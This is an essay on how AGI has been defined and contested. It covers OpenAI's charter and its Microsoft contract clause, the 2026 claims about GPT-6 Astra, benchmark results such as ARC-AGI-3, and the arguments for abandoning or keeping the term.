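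OpenAI has also used a second definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on its website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A machine that answered every question brilliantly but never acted unprompted might meet this definition but not the charter's, while a collection of dull, specialised robots that did most paid jobs might meet only the charter's. Journalists mixed the two ideas from the start. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the charter's economic wording but described OpenAI's aim as making machines smarter than people.

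### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Such gaps do little harm in a mission statement, but in 2019 OpenAI put almost the same words into a contract with Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology (The Daily Star, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). OpenAI meant to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (company announcement, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

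The 36-page contract became public in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The charter's definition has "systems" instead of "a system". If Drexler's pool of specialised services did most paid work, it would therefore fit the charter but perhaps not the contract.

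OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. Any such system would fall outside Microsoft's licences, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* explained. Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The two companies could therefore sign without agreeing on what AGI was.

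Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Information reported this condition in December 2024, and Willison quotes the passage. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the condition as an addition to the charter's wording and notes that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

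As an operational definition, the profit figure still relied on judgment, because the systems needed only the ability to generate the profits, and somebody would have had to assess that ability before the money came in. The figure is also a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow program that places advertisements, while a machine that could do every job might earn nothing if competitors sold equally good ones. The condition makes more sense as protection for the investors, who would not lose their rights before OpenAI could pay them what it owed.

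Microsoft had its own target, a return of $92 billion on the roughly $13 billion it had invested by early 2023, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reported that the amount was to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. If the reported threshold for AGI included this target, the profits that a system had to be able to generate would have roughly doubled between 2025 and 2029 (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

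The companies changed the procedure again in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it, as OpenAI (2025) announced. By then Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, but three other things still depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, lasted until AGI.
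- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Its share of OpenAI's revenue lasted until the panel verified AGI.

If OpenAI had sales of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a tenth of them (both figures are invented), a verdict one year earlier that its systems were AGI would have saved OpenAI $5 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer a low standard for AGI and Microsoft a high one, whatever either company believed about the technology.

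The panel meant that OpenAI no longer judged its own claim to have reached AGI, but appointing a panel did not settle what should count as AGI. Courts regularly apply vague standards, such as whether a driver took reasonable care, but they can compare each case with thousands of earlier ones, while a panel on AGI would have had none.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would go on paying it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause has been dropped, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that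 it is gone.

In seven years the companies tried a board's opinion, a sum of money and a panel's opinion, then settled on a fixed date. The date doesn't measure intelligence, but neither company can bring 2030 forward by arguing about it. This history does not prove that AGI is impossible to define for a contract. The lawyers could have listed a hundred occupations, with a standard and a price for each. But each company would have wanted a list that suited it, and in 2019 neither could know which occupations would prove difficult. The vague term let them postpone that negotiation, but it became a problem once it seemed possible that AGI would be declared before the contract ended.

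### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

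Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have required the panel's involvement and put the company's payments to Microsoft in question. By September 2026, Brockman could give his opinion in an interview without any such consequence. Both men still had something to gain, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the hardware such models run on. Aguilera Briones fairly points out that a criterion is not false just because it comes from an interested party, though it is less suitable as a public standard.

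Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester agreed that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also accused Marcus of raising his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and now he pointed to a harder list of tasks from a bet of his own.

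Musser writes that whenever a program beat people at chess or Go, researchers used to redefine the boundary between human and machine intelligence to keep machines on the other side, but that the leading AI companies have lately been trying to remove it.

OpenAI's position is less simple than Brockman's remark suggests. Aguilera Briones points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly questioned whether the term is useful, while the company continues to raise money on the promise of building AGI. In 2026 Altman published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they put less emphasis on a future AGI and more on present problems. But OpenAI still uses the term in *Our principles*, where it expects that it will sometimes have to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. Altman can consistently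 think the word is too vague to measure anything but convenient as a name for what his company is trying to do.

### What ARC Prize and other testers made of Astra

The most striking evidence that Astra is AGI came from the ARC Prize foundation, which refused to draw that conclusion. ARC Prize defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can", and requires the system to learn as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to distinguish machines from people, because a machine might need far more trial and error to solve its unfamiliar games. In ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the median person. ARC Prize accepts that this surpasses people by its measure.

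Efficiency can also be measured in money. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought roughly 1,470 human attempts. For now, whether Astra learns as efficiently as a human depends on whether one counts moves or dollars, though computing prices may fall quickly.

The word "any" in ARC Prize's definition is the larger obstacle, because games with fixed rules test only some of the skills people can acquire. The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says the games measure one part of AGI. He thinks there will probably "never be a single test" because of the "G", which stands for "general".

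Two of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term gave Musser other reasons for doubt. Ben Goertzel, who edited the book that made the name known, has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His objection is surprisingly weak, because a machine that could do whatever an accomplished researcher can do at a desk would meet most definitions of AGI, and his own short definition, achieving complex goals with limited resources, does not include creativity. Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power for a simple question. Chollet makes the same objection, and the small number of moves Astra needs does not answer it, because moves are counted only after training ends.

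### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Marcus's harder list dates from the end of 2024, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. The bet, at odds of 10 to 1, was about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They named ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Three of the tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. More modest tasks include picking up the basics of almost any new video game within hours and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

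Marcus explains in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that developers may not use ten separate systems for the ten tasks, though they may adapt a system to each task at reasonable cost. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome, with broad discretion. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. When Astra came out, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, and that he would like to see whether Astra could. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the remark.

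A reader of the original announcement objected that very few people can write prize-winning books or make Nobel-level discoveries, so those three tasks require more than AGI. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, so it cannot pass without at least one of those three. Forrester's complaint about the goalposts is therefore reasonable if the list is meant as a minimum for AGI. But Marcus and Brundage offered the list as strong evidence of AGI, and strong evidence of an ability can require more than the ability itself does.

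### Astra against five standards

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, published a comparison of the model's known results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The Society began by admitting that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. For the Turing test, and for the Lovelace test, in which a program has to create something that its designers cannot explain, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Results from one model cannot safely be assumed to hold for a later one. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.5 at passing for human, although it was stronger in most respects.

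The table applies five standards to Astra. Where nobody has published the relevant measurement, the last column gives the nearest figure.

| Definition or test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not measured | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | Not measured | 57% for GPT-5 |
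| ARC-AGI-3 | Solving unfamiliar games as people do | Met with the Provider Adapter harness, not met with the Standard harness | 99.9% and 62.7% |
| Three-party Turing test | Judges pick the machine as the human at least half the time | Not measured | 73% for GPT-4.5 with a persona |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Not measured | 0 of 10 for earlier systems, as far as Marcus knew |

Four of the five verdicts are missing, including the one on OpenAI's definition. The computer-use score comes from OpenAI, whose *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task, against 75 minutes and a score of 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra clearly improves on the older model, but the charter compares machines with workers, and much paid work does not happen on a screen. Astra's other results vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics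 test FrontierMath and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

Some of the missing measurements would mainly take time. Researchers could run the Turing test on Astra in a few weeks, and anyone patient enough could grade the model on the ten abilities. Two of the Marcus-Brundage tasks look within reach, since Astra has mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games and, by OpenAI's account, put the proposed Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form. The judges would still have to decide whether simple abstract games are an adequate substitute for video games, and whether one proof is enough to show that Astra can do the same with proofs in general. Before anyone could measure Astra against the charter, somebody would have to answer the questions about tools, prices and the meaning of "most".

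Chen and colleagues already counted the LLMs of early 2026 as AGI in their *Nature* article, so they would presumably count Astra too. Brockman and Huang may have had a similar standard in mind, in which case AGI had arrived at least seven months before they announced it.

### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers would prefer the field to stop aiming at AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

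- Illusion of consensus: people share a word and assume that they share a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: when the goal is vague, researchers can run an experiment first and decide afterwards what it confirmed.
- Presuming value-neutrality: choices about what matters pass for technical ones. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the examples.
- Goal lottery: luck or money makes a goal popular, although its merits do not justify it. The examples include OpenAI's economic definition and the pursuit of record scores on benchmarks.
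- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's being "general" to put off deciding what it is for. Machine learning alone has at least eight notions of generality, from handling a variety of tasks to doing something that surprises people.
- Normalised exclusion: the field grows used to setting its goals without other disciplines and communities.

The Microsoft contract illustrates the illusion of consensus well, because two companies signed the same definition of AGI while one expected to build it and the other thought it was a fantasy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard privacy and fairness as contested terms too, and think that open disagreement helps people adapt those ideas to new circumstances. They think the harm comes when nobody mentions the disagreement, so their criticism does not cover Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI and asked people to discuss their differences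 openly.

The word "AGI" is harder to blame for the other problems. Researchers chased record scores in translation and image recognition when few of them spoke of AGI, and they would probably go on doing so if the word disappeared. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. This is sensible advice for most projects, because specific goals are easier to test. A hospital can tell, for example, whether a program misses fewer tumours than its radiologists do. But a list of specific goals leaves out what the first AGI researchers wanted, a system that can handle tasks nobody had put on the list. If the field needs one unifying goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI.

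Other critics doubt that AGI's arrival would be much of an event, however AGI is defined. Nobody needed a panel to confirm that Apollo 11 had landed on the moon, but if a company announced AGI tomorrow, it and its customers would have the same software as the day before. Economic effects depend on how people use a technology. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rebuild them around the new machines. The power of an AI system likewise depends on what people connect it to and what they let it do. A definition based only on the system's abilities is therefore a poor guide to its effects, and it might take historians to say when the important change happened.

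This is a strong argument against treating an announcement as a reason to sack staff or rewrite laws overnight. It is weaker when the developer is also the user, because an AI company that builds a better AI researcher can use it immediately, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. A regulator who wants to prevent harm also can't rely on a term that applies only in hindsight, and needs a threshold that people can check beforehand. That threshold can be a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and need not involve generality.

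### A destination seen from far away

Defenders of the term compare it to the destination of a road trip. A family driving from Madrid to Berlin can cover the first thousand kilometres without deciding whether "Berlin" means the city limits, the Brandenburg Gate or a cousin's flat, because the route is the same. They only have to decide once they reach the suburbs. In the same way, a goal can be clear enough to set a direction from far away but too vague to settle whether one has arrived.

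In 2002, when every program was narrow, Goertzel and his colleagues could work towards AGI without defining exactly what would count as AGI. The argument over the term has grown worse as machines have improved, as one would expect if they have reached the point where the definitions give different answers. "Closer to AGI" can still be a useful phrase when "AGI has arrived" is not, because people can agree that a machine is closer without agreeing on exactly where AGI begins. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition before they could make money depend on AGI.

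But the meanings of AGI may be much further apart than those of "Berlin", which all lie within a few kilometres of one another. A system that outperforms people at most paid work, one that learns as efficiently as a child and one that matches an educated adult on ten abilities could turn out to be very different, even if the early progress towards them is the same. The evidence so far is mixed. Newer models tend to improve on most benchmarks together, which suggests that progress is shared. Yet GPT-5 doubled GPT-4's total on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues without gaining a point for storing memories.

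### Choosing the definition first

Aguilera Briones proposes keeping the term but having people settle its meaning before they judge a claim about AGI. They would first score a definition on five criteria of fitness for public use, then ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it. The procedure is intended for governments and other bodies that have to use definitions written by others.

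The paper tries the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It groups the definitions by what they count as the achievement:

- Definitions based on performance at tasks support the claim.
- Definitions based on a scheme of capabilities, on a psychological profile or on efficient learning do not.
- Economic definitions give no verdict without evidence that machines are replacing labour.
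- The sceptical position, that the term has no measurable content, refuses to answer yes or no.

The claim is easy to meet because it requires only "many" tasks, though its mention of a well-educated adult makes it sound demanding. Anyone who uses that adult as the standard, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, has to test all ten abilities.

These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025 and on one person's scoring, and the paper calls for independent trials. Some of the evidence is already out of date. For efficient learning, the paper cites a competition in which the best entry of 2025 solved 24 per cent of the private ARC puzzles, but Astra has since used fewer moves than most people in the harder third version. A sceptic who relied on that figure would have to reconsider, or explain why counting moves is the wrong measure. An advantage of the procedure is that it shows which verdict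 is affected.

It cannot show which definition is right, and a company could still pick one that its product already meets. Preregistration, which Jones and Bergen used for their Turing test, would partly remedy this. In August 2026 OpenAI could have named in advance the occupations, the standard of work, the price and the outside judges that would decide whether Astra met the charter's definition. Marcus could then have checked Brockman's claim that "we're there".
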